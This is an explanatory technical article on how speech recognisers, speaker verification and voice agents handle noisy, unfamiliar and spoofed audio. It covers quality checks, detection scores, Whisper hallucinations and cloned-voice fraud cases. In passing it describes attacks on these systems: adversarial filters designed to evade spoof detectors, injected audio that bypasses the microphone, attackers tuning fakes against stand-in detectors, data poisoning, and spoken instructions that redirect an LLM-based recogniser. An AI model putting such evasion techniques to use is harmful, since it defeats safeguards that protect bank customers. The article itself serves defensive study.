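# Detecting unfamiliar or spoofed audio in speech systems and deciding when to capture again

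## What a speech system hears, and three ways an input can be wrong

Speech systems turn recorded speech into text, a decision about who is talking, or an action. A speech recogniser produces text. Speaker verification, which some banks use on their telephone lines, checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A voice agent holds spoken conversations and can act on what the speaker says, for example by paying a bill. All of them work from a capture, which is one recording of a speaker's turn as the system receives it. That recording may be noisy, unlike anything in the system's training data, forged, or built to mislead. The operator must then decide whether to act on the capture or request a second capture because the first looks doubtful.

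### From the mouth to the model

Suppose a customer tells her bank's voice agent to pay a friend fifteen pounds. Her voice reaches the phone as pressure waves, mixed with echoes from the room and noise from a radio and a neighbour's drill. The further she stands from the phone, the larger the share of reflected sound. The microphone turns pressure into voltage and flattens the peaks if she shouts. Software on the phone usually suppresses noise and evens out the volume. Engineers tune that software mainly for human listeners, so it can remove detail that a model would have used.

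A converter then measures the voltage thousands of times a second. A recording can't hold frequencies above half this sampling rate. A narrowband telephone line samples at 8 kHz, so it loses everything above 4 kHz, including much of the difference between "s" and "f".

Next a codec compresses the result for transmission. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition of a public contest in detecting faked speech, whose test recordings include severely compressed audio. One of the telephone codecs used runs at 4.75 to 12.2 kilobits a second. Uncompressed 8 kHz audio at the usual 16 bits per sample takes 128 kilobits a second, so even the codec's best setting keeps less than a tenth of the data. The organisers then converted these narrowband recordings back up to 16 kHz and stored them with the rest, so a file's stated sampling rate is poor evidence of what it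 contains. Finally the network loses or delays some packets, and the receiving software fills the gaps with estimated sound.

A speech recogniser receives audio as a list of numbers. It typically cuts the list into slices of a few hundredths of a second and outputs the words that its training makes most probable. It can output words even when the audio contains no clear words, and if it outputs "fifty" in place of "fifteen", the transcript reads just as fluently.

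Speaker verification largely ignores the words. In the system that Wang and colleagues used, a neural network condenses the capture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should stay much the same whatever the person says. The system compares this embedding with the one stored when the customer enrolled and scores how closely they match. The voice agent adds a language model and access to other software, or uses a single model that takes in sound directly, and in either design a misheard word can lead to a payment of fifty pounds.

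A good match does not prove that the customer is there, because a recording of her voice also matches, sometimes very well. Designers therefore add a countermeasure, a detector that scores how likely a capture is to be bona fide, meaning spoken live by the person who is there and not faked. *AuthGlass* (2025), a benchmark for voice login on smart glasses, puts this liveness check before the identity check and specifies which check should stop each attack. A cloned voice should fail the liveness check, but only the identity check can stop a thief who puts on the stolen glasses and speaks in his own voice, because his speech is live.

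### Unfamiliar, spoofed and adversarial audio

A man with a heavy cold calls his bank from a bus stop, and the speaker verification system rejects him. His audio is genuine but out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. An accent, a cheap headset or a narrowband line can have the same effect, depending on the training data.

The ASVspoof contests show how narrow that data can be. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes the recordings of the earlier editions as relatively free of noise and of traces left by coding and transmission. According to Wang and colleagues, the source speech came from about 100 people in an anechoic chamber, a room built to have no echo. A countermeasure trained on these recordings had no examples of speech from everyday places such as kitchens or bus stops. For the 2024 edition, the organisers moved to a collection of more than 4,000 speakers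 on assorted devices. This is closer to real use, but the speakers are reading English aloud, which customers don't do when they talk to their banks.

A spoof is a replayed, synthetic or converted voice presented as bona fide speech. In a replay, someone plays a recording of the target's voice, as when a teenager plays a recording of his mother to get a smart speaker to approve a purchase. Synthesis generates speech in the target's voice from typed text. In voice conversion, a person speaks and software makes the voice sound like the target's, which lets the impostor hold a conversation.

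How a fake enters the system matters as much as how it was made. The teenager played his recording into a microphone, so the sound passed through a loudspeaker and a room, and both left traces. Injection feeds audio directly into the digital path, bypassing the microphone, so a detector that looks for loudspeaker traces will find none. Wang and colleagues build one of their two contest tracks on this case, with synthetic and converted speech entering a telephone line "without any acoustic propagation".

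The older literature ties a voice's origin to its point of entry. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) divided its contest into "physical access" (replay in simulated rooms) and "logical access" (synthesis and conversion). This division kept the experiment simple, but it is a poor guide for building a defence, since a synthetic voice can be played through a loudspeaker and an old recording can be sent directly over the line. A threat list should keep origin and point of entry in separate columns.

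Adversarial audio is sound altered by calculation so that a model produces the wrong output. For example, a smart speaker might transcribe ordinary-sounding music in a video clip as an order for something nobody in the house wanted. People in the room can't reliably detect the alteration, because it targets the model and may be inaudible or sound like slight distortion.

Attackers can also combine the methods. Seven of the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set add an adversarial filter to a spoof. One type of filter makes the fake harder for a spoof detector to catch, and another makes speaker verification more likely to accept it. The weakest attack in the set, a voice conversion, became more threatening when the organisers added the second type of filter. A clean result from a spoof detector is therefore weaker evidence that audio is genuine when an attacker may have designed the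 audio to get past that detector.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also lists data poisoning, a family of attacks in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. This damage occurs before the system captures any input, so recording again will not repair it.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a countermeasure scores ten captures, giving high scores to speech it rates as bona fide. The five bona fide captures score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the five spoofs score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The operator accepts everything above 4.5.

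The bona fide capture that scored 3 falls below the threshold and is rejected. This is a false rejection, and its rate is one in five, or 20%. The spoof that scored 6 is accepted, which is a false acceptance, and that rate is also 20%. (The ASVspoof papers call a false rejection a miss and a false acceptance a false alarm, which can confuse readers who expect an alarm to signal a spoof.) Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A threshold of 6.5 rejects every spoof but also two of the five bona fide captures, while a threshold of 2.5 accepts every bona fide capture but also two of the spoofs.

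The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection rate equals the false acceptance rate. Here it is 20%. Speaker verification uses the same measure, with other people's voices in place of spoofs. Wang and colleagues' verification system had an EER of about 5% when it only had to tell real speakers apart, and a much higher EER when spoofs replaced the other speakers.

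AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random bona fide capture outscores a random spoof. The example has 25 such pairs. The bona fide captures that scored 9, 8 and 7 each outscore all five spoofs, the one that scored 5 outscores four, and the one that scored 3 outscores three. The bona fide capture therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5.

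The EER and the AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. A change of handset might add 5 to all ten scores, which would leave both figures the same, but the threshold of 4.5 would then accept all five spoofs. The system lacks calibration, which means its scores do not match the probabilities they are meant to represent. *QBFF* (2026), a preprint on spoof detection, states that among recordings a calibrated detector rates at 90%, "approximately 90% should be genuine". It also warns that a detector can separate the classes well and still make errors at a fixed threshold.

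Expressing the score as a log-likelihood ratio makes calibration usable. This ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely a capture is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a sound pattern turns up in 8% of bona fide captures and 2% of spoofs. The pattern is four times as likely in bona fide speech, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Positive values favour bona fide speech, negative values favour a spoof, and zero favours neither.

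To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, the operator has to estimate how common spoofs are. Wang and colleagues assume 5%, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that a capture is genuine before its score is considered. The pattern above raises those odds to 76 to 1. A capture with a log-likelihood ratio of −3 fits the spoof hypothesis about 20 times better, but because the odds started at 19 to 1, they end up roughly even. With calibrated scores, the operator can set the threshold before seeing any test results. Wang and colleagues treat a false acceptance as ten times as bad as a false rejection, and under their assumptions the system should accept any capture with a log-likelihood ratio above −0.64.

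### Why the cause decides whether repeating helps

Suppose a lorry drives past as a customer says "fifteen". By the time she repeats herself, the lorry has gone, so the second capture is very likely better. If passing noise causes 5% of captures from genuine customers to fail, and the noise on each attempt is independent, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time.

That arithmetic does not hold for the man with the cold. Ten seconds later he still has the cold and is on the same line, so the system will probably turn him away again for the same reason. Asking him to repeat himself takes up his time, tries his patience, and gives the system little new information.

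Asking for another capture helps an impostor by giving them another attempt. If a countermeasure accepts 5% of spoofs and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.75% with two attempts and 14.3% with three. The real figure could be lower, since the same file sent twice down a clean digital path should get much the same score. It could also be higher, because an impostor can learn from a rejection. The people who built the ASVspoof 5 attacks could query stand-in detectors and adjust the attacks according to the scores. A system that reports why it rejected a capture would give an attacker some of the same help.

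When the channel is compromised, a second capture gives no new information about it. If malicious software on the phone has replaced the microphone's signal, every new recording comes through the same software, no matter how many times the customer repeats herself.

An operator with a doubtful capture can respond in five ways:

- accept it and carry on;
- capture again, with the same words or with a challenge, a randomly chosen speaking task set to expose a cloned voice;
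- change channel, for example by asking for confirmation in the bank's app or by ringing back on a number already on file;
- pass the matter to a person;
- refuse.

These have different drawbacks, and the right choice depends on what is at stake in the request as well as on the score. *AuthGlass* assumes that noise, changes in the user's voice and device conditions will sometimes lock out the rightful wearer, so it provides a second way to log in. Any design that expects to reject rightful users sometimes needs a similar fallback, so that someone like the man with the cold can still log in.

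### What a cloned voice can cost

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received an urgent request on WhatsApp for help with an overseas transaction. It seemed to come from the chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. A man who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned and confirmed the instruction. Molesini had the finance department send the money, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The loss was €95 million, according to Balmer's Reuters report of 25 September 2026, *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*. The report relies on two unnamed sources, who said the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment.

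Reuters reports that roughly €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* reports €59 million recovered, which accounts for the difference. It also reports that a judge signed a seizure order in May that froze €13 million in Portugal, so the case does not depend on the two sources alone.

The fraudsters deceived a person. Nothing in either account suggests that speaker verification or a countermeasure processed the call, so the loss is not evidence of how well such systems work. It does bear on the advice to change channel, which protects only when the defender picks the new channel. Molesini received confirmation by telephone after a written message, but the fraudsters had supplied that second channel too.

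A larger American case follows the same pattern. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* describes a New York indictment of three people accused of imitating chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, in calls to accounting staff. A supposed lawyer then told the employee where to wire the money. No court has tested these allegations. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* notes that the scheme did not require breaking a biometric system, because employees took a familiar voice as proof of identity. In one incident, at a New York investment bank in October 2024, an employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office, which had not been on the call, stopped it before the money left.

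## Checking sound quality and spotting unfamiliar input

Measuring the sound before any large model processes it takes less computation than any other way of judging a capture. Each measurement indicates a particular fault, such as background noise, so the system can ask the caller to move away from a radio, which is more useful to her than just being asked to repeat herself. These measurements can't show that speech is bona fide, because an impostor who injects a clean file will pass them all.

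### Six checks on the signal

| Check | What it catches | What the system can tell the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Speech present | Silence, hold music, a muted microphone | "I can't hear you. Is your microphone on?" |
| Duration | A turn cut off at the start or end | "I only caught part of that." |
| Clipping | Shouting, or a mouth too close to the microphone | "Please hold the phone a little further away." |
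| Signal-to-noise ratio | Traffic, a radio, other people talking | "It's noisy there. Can you move somewhere quieter?" |
| Bandwidth | A narrowband line or a poor headset | "This line is muffled. Could you call through the app?" |
| Packet loss | Gaps in the network connection | "The connection dropped. Please say the amount again." |

The speech check comes first because the other checks rely on it. A voice activity detector, usually a small model, labels each short slice of sound as speech or something else. The system can use those labels to work out how long the caller spoke. If a ten-second file contains only half a second of speech, that speech is too short to hold a payment instruction.

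The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 8 dB it has about six times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Software usually estimates the noise from the pauses between words. If the phone's noise suppression has already silenced those pauses, the ratio looks excellent even if the suppression has damaged the words.

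The clipping check finds flattened peaks by counting runs of consecutive samples at the maximum value. If other software turned the volume down after the clipping, the flattened peaks are below the maximum, so the check has to look for them at any level.

The system measures bandwidth by finding the frequency above which the recording has almost no energy, ignoring the file's stated sampling rate. Repeating the sentence on the same line won't restore the missing frequencies, so the system should either suggest another channel or work with the recording it has.

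Packet loss is best measured from the network software, which records which packets never arrived, because estimated sound may hide the gaps in the recording. The position of the losses matters as well as the rate. A ten-second turn sent in 20-millisecond packets contains 500 packets, so losing ten is a 2% loss. The caller's words probably survive if those ten are scattered, but ten consecutive losses remove a fifth of a second, long enough to cut the "not" from "do not pay".

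### Scoring how unfamiliar a capture is

The six checks test for faults that people anticipated. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch the rest by scoring how far a capture lies from a model's training data. Four scores are common in the literature, and they rely on different assumptions.

**Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities that add up to 1:

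pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value marks the input as unfamiliar. This assumes that a model spreads its probability more widely for inputs unlike its training data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the score on speech. They trained a small network to recognise individual speech sounds in English, then mixed its test recordings with noise from airports, streets and restaurants at roughly 5 dB. The score separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. It was less effective at detecting Chinese speech, which was not in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.85.

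A second network in the same paper was much more robust to noise, with an error rate of 29.7% on the ordinary test recordings and 30.4% on the distorted ones. Because the noise hardly affected its answers or its probabilities, the average AUROC fell to 0.80. Adding a module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones raised it to 0.97. So maximum softmax probability mostly detects input that confuses the model. That may be enough for an operator if the recogniser is the only model in use, but speaker verification uses the same recording and may be less robust to noise.

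**Energy.** The softmax function discards the overall size of the logits. Take a classifier with three possible answers. One capture gives logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another gives 4, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both captures get a maximum probability of 0.9995. The energy score keeps the size:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The first capture has an energy of about −10 and the second about −4. Higher energy indicates a less familiar input, so the second capture is now the suspicious one. Training on familiar inputs lowers their energy, but the method also assumes that other inputs keep a higher energy, which nothing guarantees.

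*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows why maximum softmax probability loses information. Its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so the two differences partly cancel. In the paper's main comparison, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, using energy instead reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and fell on two of the six test collections. These tests used images, so the results justify trying energy on speech but don't show that it works there.

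**Mahalanobis distance.** This score works on an embedding, and it asks how far the embedding z lies from the average training embedding μ:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. Dividing by it gives deviations less weight in directions where the training data varies more. The method assumes that the training embeddings follow a single Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

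A version with two measured quantities in place of an embedding shows how this can go wrong. An operator's training calls average 20 dB signal-to-noise, with a standard deviation of 5, and 7 kHz bandwidth, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two are uncorrelated, so the squared distance is the sum of two squares. A new call arrives at 8 dB and 3.4 kHz:

- signal-to-noise: ((8 − 20) / 5)² = 5.76
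- bandwidth: ((3.4 − 7) / 0.5)² = 51.84
- total: 57.6

If the Gaussian assumption holds, 99% of training calls have a squared distance below 9.21. The new call is far over this limit, and bandwidth accounts for 90% of its score. But 3.4 kHz is the bandwidth of an ordinary telephone line, and at 8 dB a person would understand the caller without much trouble. A wideband call at 5 dB is noisier, yet it scores 9.0 and passes. The distance measures how rare such a call was in the training data, not how hard it is to understand.

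One remedy is to group familiar audio into several classes, each with its own average. The detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures the distance to the closest class average, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Its classes are the classifier's possible outputs, but an operator could use types of line instead. If telephone calls get their own average of 15 dB and 3.4 kHz, the same call scores 1.96 and passes. This is only safe if the recogniser and the other models can handle telephone speech, because otherwise the new class removes a useful warning.

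**Nearest neighbours.** The system stores the embeddings of many acceptable captures and measures the distance from the new one to its k-th closest neighbour:

dₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The nearest-neighbour method assumes that distance in the embedding reflects the differences that matter and that the stored set covers the honest callers, but it doesn't assume the stored embeddings follow a particular distribution. The result also depends on k, the number of neighbours used. If an operator adds 20 telephone calls to a store of 1,000 wideband ones, a new telephone call finds ten similar calls nearby and passes with k = 10. With k = 50, at least 30 of its neighbours have to be wideband calls, so it looks like an outlier again.

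Which distance works better depends on the embedding. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a model that summarises news articles, again with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar texts. With embeddings from the model's input side, the Mahalanobis detector let through 40% of unfamiliar texts on average and the nearest-neighbour detector 61%. With embeddings from the output side, the figures were 42% and 39%. Both did badly when the unfamiliar texts were close to the familiar ones, and the input-side Mahalanobis detector let through 92% of news from a different publisher. A speech detector may well have the same weakness with mildly unfamiliar accents or microphones, and only a test on the operator's own calls can show whether it does.

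Hofmann and colleagues also point out that averaging embeddings can hide unfamiliar input. Language models produce one embedding per token (a word or piece of a word), and detectors commonly average them before measuring the distance. In their toy example, familiar sequences contain one point near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones contain points near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are about (0, 0), so the detector cannot distinguish them. Averaging has the same problem in speech, where two strange seconds in a 20-second capture make up a tenth of the average.

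Scoring short windows and keeping the worst score avoids this but raises the false alarm rate. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a capture with ten windows has a 9.6% chance of at least one. The operator therefore has to set the limit using whole captures, each scored by its worst window.

### When the recogniser is confident and wrong

Recognisers already assign a softmax probability to each token they output, and many systems report this as confidence. But the probability depends on the preceding text as well as the sound. Once a recogniser has output "thank you for", it assigns a high probability to "watching" whatever the microphone picked up.

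Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI that covers 99 languages, is the best-documented case of a system producing words from audio without speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran it on clips that contained no speech, so the correct transcript was empty. The large-v3 version output words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone (61.9%), 97% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% for all three types of audio.

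Other studies get different numbers for the same model, partly because they use different sounds and counting rules. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates of 75% on a collection of everyday sounds and 95.2% on one of city sounds. A much smaller version of Whisper had rates of 81.9% and 67% on the same collections, so a bigger model is not reliably better. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any non-empty transcript as a hallucination, which is the strictest rule and the easiest to apply. These figures vary too much for an operator to rely on any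 one of them, but all are too high for a system that acts on what it transcribes.

Whisper's original code discards a segment when the model's estimated probability of no speech exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Both conditions have to hold, so the code keeps fluent invented text with high token probabilities even when the model estimates that nobody spoke. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models in production, doesn't offer these settings.

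A separate voice activity detector is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the text. It also makes it practical to check outputs against a list of phrases that Whisper repeatedly invents. Zolkepli merged public lists of these into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings in which a voice activity detector found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. Around a fifth of outputs also matched on recordings with speech, and some callers do say listed phrases such as "thank you". So the system should check for speech first and use the list only when the detector finds none.

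Retraining the recogniser to output nothing for non-speech audio can also make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, output words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it output nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, so a caller who says "no, no, no" could get an empty transcript.

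To fix this, Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of the phrases the model often invented, so that it had examples of when to transcribe them. The best version output words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still output words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The test phrases were also synthetic, so the 82.7% figure may overstate how well the method works on real speech.

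An operator who tests only on clean recordings will rarely see these failures. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clips that made large-v3 invent text or repeat itself. The yield was 54.7% in a collection of unedited YouTube audio, 2.9% in meeting recordings, and 0.41% in podcasts and videos already trimmed to the speech.

### Confidence on real speech

Silence is an extreme case, but confidence is also unreliable when someone is talking. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed 400 English sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels and ran them through a medium-sized Whisper model. After they removed obvious hallucinations, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7 between −18 and −5 dB, where the noise has at least three times the power of the speech. Above 5 dB, a range that includes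 the telephone call in the example, the figure was still 5%.

Huo and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax. If there are two candidate words and their logits differ by 2.2, the likelier word has a probability of 0.90. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75. They applied this only to tokens that a small classifier flagged as overconfident. Calibration improved in the noisiest range, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The scores were hardly any better at telling right tokens from wrong ones, with the equal error rate falling only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

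Commercial recognisers have the same limits. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine recognisers, including those of Amazon, Google and IBM, on 90 English recordings. They flagged every word below a confidence threshold as a suspected error. Depending on the recogniser, this caught 36% to 64% of the errors, and 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong.

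For Whisper, flags caught an average of 54% of wrong words, and an average of 48% of flags were right. At those rates, a transcript with 80 wrong words would get about 90 flags, 43 on wrong words and 47 on correct ones, and 37 errors would have no flag. These figures are optimistic because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after the fact. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for one recogniser to 0.94 for another, so a threshold that suits one product is a poor guide for another.

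Words that a recogniser drops have no confidence score because they aren't in the transcript, and Kuhn and colleagues had to leave out 7,489 of them. If the recogniser drops "not" from "do not pay Anna", every remaining word can still have a high score.

The same paper tested whether underlining suspect words helps people correct transcripts. Thirty-six German speakers, working in real time, removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% with a moderate amount and 45% with a lot, differences small enough to be due to chance. A voice agent that reads back its low-confidence words has a different task, because the caller knows what she meant. But it would still query many correct words and miss many wrong ones, so for a payment it makes more sense to read back the amount and the payee every time.

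A dedicated confidence model can do better than raw token probabilities. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, retrained Whisper to take a recording and its transcript and score each word. Their smallest version matched an existing confidence model on familiar data and beat it on eight unfamiliar datasets. This method can't score words missing from the transcript.

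### Recognisers built on language models

Many newer recognisers feed sound into a large language model, which helps with rare names and mixed languages. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe four ways in which such a model can produce fluent text that departs from the sound:

- Translation: a speaker mixes Chinese and English, and the transcript puts everything into one language.
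- Instruction execution: someone says "please translate" and the recogniser translates instead of writing the words down.
- Repetition: the transcript loops on a phrase that the speaker said once.
- Deletion: most of what the speaker said is missing.

Instruction execution matters most for a voice agent, because speech from the caller or a television in the room can change what the recogniser does. None of the checks described so far would detect this, since the signal may be perfect and the recogniser's confidence high.

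At each step of the transcription, their correction method keeps the most probable token and every other token whose log-probability is within 0.60 of it. These other tokens have at least 55% of the top token's probability. In a Chinese sentence that contains the English word "deadline", the model might give 0.40 to the Chinese translation, 0.25 to "deadline" and 0.10 to something else. The cut-off is 0.22, so the method keeps the first two. It then builds a summary of the sound that the model is attending to at that moment, scores the remaining tokens against it, and picks the best match. The method needs no retraining or second model.

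The method removed 38.8% to 57.1% of the failures in four recognisers, as judged by an automatic detector. It changed the word error rate on ordinary English speech by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The detector counted 3,997 of the test's 8,800 failures as removed. Kuang and colleagues compared those 3,997 outputs with the correct transcripts and found that 28.8% were faithful, 52% contained ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still hallucinations. Only about 13% of the original failures therefore became faithful transcripts.

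Performance was also much worse on recordings from open speech collections, where 17.3% of the removed failures became faithful, than on synthetic speech, where 51.5% did. The test consisted of known failures, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in normal use. Most importantly for operators, turning a hallucination into an ordinary error can make it harder to notice, because one wrong digit is less obvious than a transcript in the wrong language.

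### Giving a set of answers

A recogniser could also return several candidates when it is unsure. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that the right answer is among them with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. The operator collects n calls with known answers and scores each by how badly the model fitted the right answer, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to that answer. The operator then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit. With 99 calls and a 90% guarantee, that is the 90th score. On a new call, the system returns every answer whose score is within the limit.

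This suits a voice agent that has to pick from a short list. If the set for a payment contains only "fifteen", the agent can confirm it. If it contains "fifteen" and "fifty", the agent can ask which one the customer meant.

Conformal prediction is harder to apply to whole transcripts because the number of possible sentences is enormous. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2023) adapts it to beam search, which builds several candidate sequences in parallel. Researchers have also applied it to related speech tasks. *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) used a language model to propose sets of words for gaps that a recogniser had left in a TED talk, and *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) produced sets of possible emotions. Neither of these two speech papers shows that the approach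 would work for a bank's payment calls.

The guarantee requires the new call and the calibration calls to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. An out-of-distribution call breaks that condition, so the guarantee fails on the calls where an operator most wants it. The guarantee is also an average over all callers. If 90% of customers use the app and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and 10% use a telephone line and their sets contain it 45% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

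### Whose speech counts as unfamiliar

Averages can hide problems that affect particular groups of speakers, as well as problems on telephone lines. In a 2024 study summarised by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. Aphasia is a language impairment, often caused by a stroke, and many people who have it pause for a long time between words. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses.

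This fits the results on silence, because a long pause gives the recogniser audio with no words in it. Removing pauses before transcription should help. Ending the caller's turn after a fixed silence would make matters worse, since the system would cut off the same people mid-sentence and then tell them it only caught part of what they said.

Differences between languages are much larger. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate was about 0.01 for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 1.44 for Somali, 1.58 for Khmer and 1.81 for Amharic. A rate above 1 is possible because inserted characters count as errors, and it means the transcript is useless. English tests do not reveal such failures. One Malaysian version of Whisper matched large-v3 on English audiobooks, with 3.5% of words wrong, but its character error rate for the typical language was 1.05,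 compared with 0.075 for large-v3.

Large-v3 got 3.5% of words wrong on audiobooks but 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which people often switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence. Accent alone can't explain the gap, because spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe than reading aloud and the recordings differ too. Whatever the cause, the audiobook figure doesn't apply to a Malaysian bank's customers.

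These numbers don't transfer to older callers, children or people with a particular regional accent. The operator has to measure each group separately and count false alarms as well as transcription errors, because a low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 genuine calls come from people with a speech impairment, and a detector flags 100 of the 10,000 as unfamiliar. If 60 of the flagged calls are from people with an impairment, the system is querying 30% of their calls and 0.4% of everyone else's. Like the man with the cold, callers with an impairment gain nothing from repeating themselves.

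## Detecting replayed, synthetic and converted voices

A bad line can raise an unfamiliarity score as easily as a cloned voice can, and a good clone may score low. A countermeasure is trained more specifically, on recordings labelled bona fide or spoof, and learns whichever differences best separate the two groups. It can be very accurate on the kinds of fakes it trained on, but its error rate is often several times higher on other fakes, other recording conditions and ordinary calls.

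### From waveform to score

The main parts of a countermeasure are a front end, which turns the sound into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a score.

The simplest front end is a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A detector can also feed the waveform directly into a neural network. RawNet2, an older detector that researchers still use as a baseline, does this with filters that respond to short patterns and a second network that follows those patterns over time.

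Most leading systems now use a self-supervised front end, a large model trained on unlabeled speech. Wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking the correct content for hidden parts of a recording from among decoys. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that XLS-R, the multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, learned from 436,000 hours of audio. Microsoft's WavLM also learns by filling gaps, partly in noisy or overlapping speech. Neither model needs fake speech until developers train the classifier, when they often adjust the front end as well.

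XLS-R processes sound in 24 layers. The early ones keep fine acoustic detail, and the later ones represent speech sounds and meaning. Traces of fakery could appear at any level, so Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speech*, use a weighted sum of all the layers:

H = Σₗ αₗHₗ

Hₗ is the output of layer l. A softmax turns numbers learned in training into the weights α, so giving one layer more weight leaves less for the others.

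AASIST, a widely used classifier, treats moments and frequency bands as points in a graph and learns which connections between them matter. A slight high-frequency buzz might be weak evidence of spoofing on its own but strong evidence if it recurs at the start of every vowel.

The classifier also has to reduce hundreds of short slices to a single score. A plain average can hide a brief trace of spoofing, just as it can hide a brief unfamiliar sound. Fan and colleagues use attention, which gives each slice a learned weight. If a trace raises a feature from 0 to 1 in two of ten slices, a plain average gives 0.2. If attention gives each of those two slices a weight of 0.4, the weighted average is 0.8.

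Developers usually augment the training recordings too, by adding noise or echo, compressing the audio or changing its speed, so that the detector learns from more conditions. Augmentation can improve or worsen detection. Fan and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives real and fake clips equal weight. Random distortion of the waveform raised one detector's score on speech from 74.8 to 79.5. With a stronger detector, extra alterations designed for speech lowered the score from 84.4 to 80.5.

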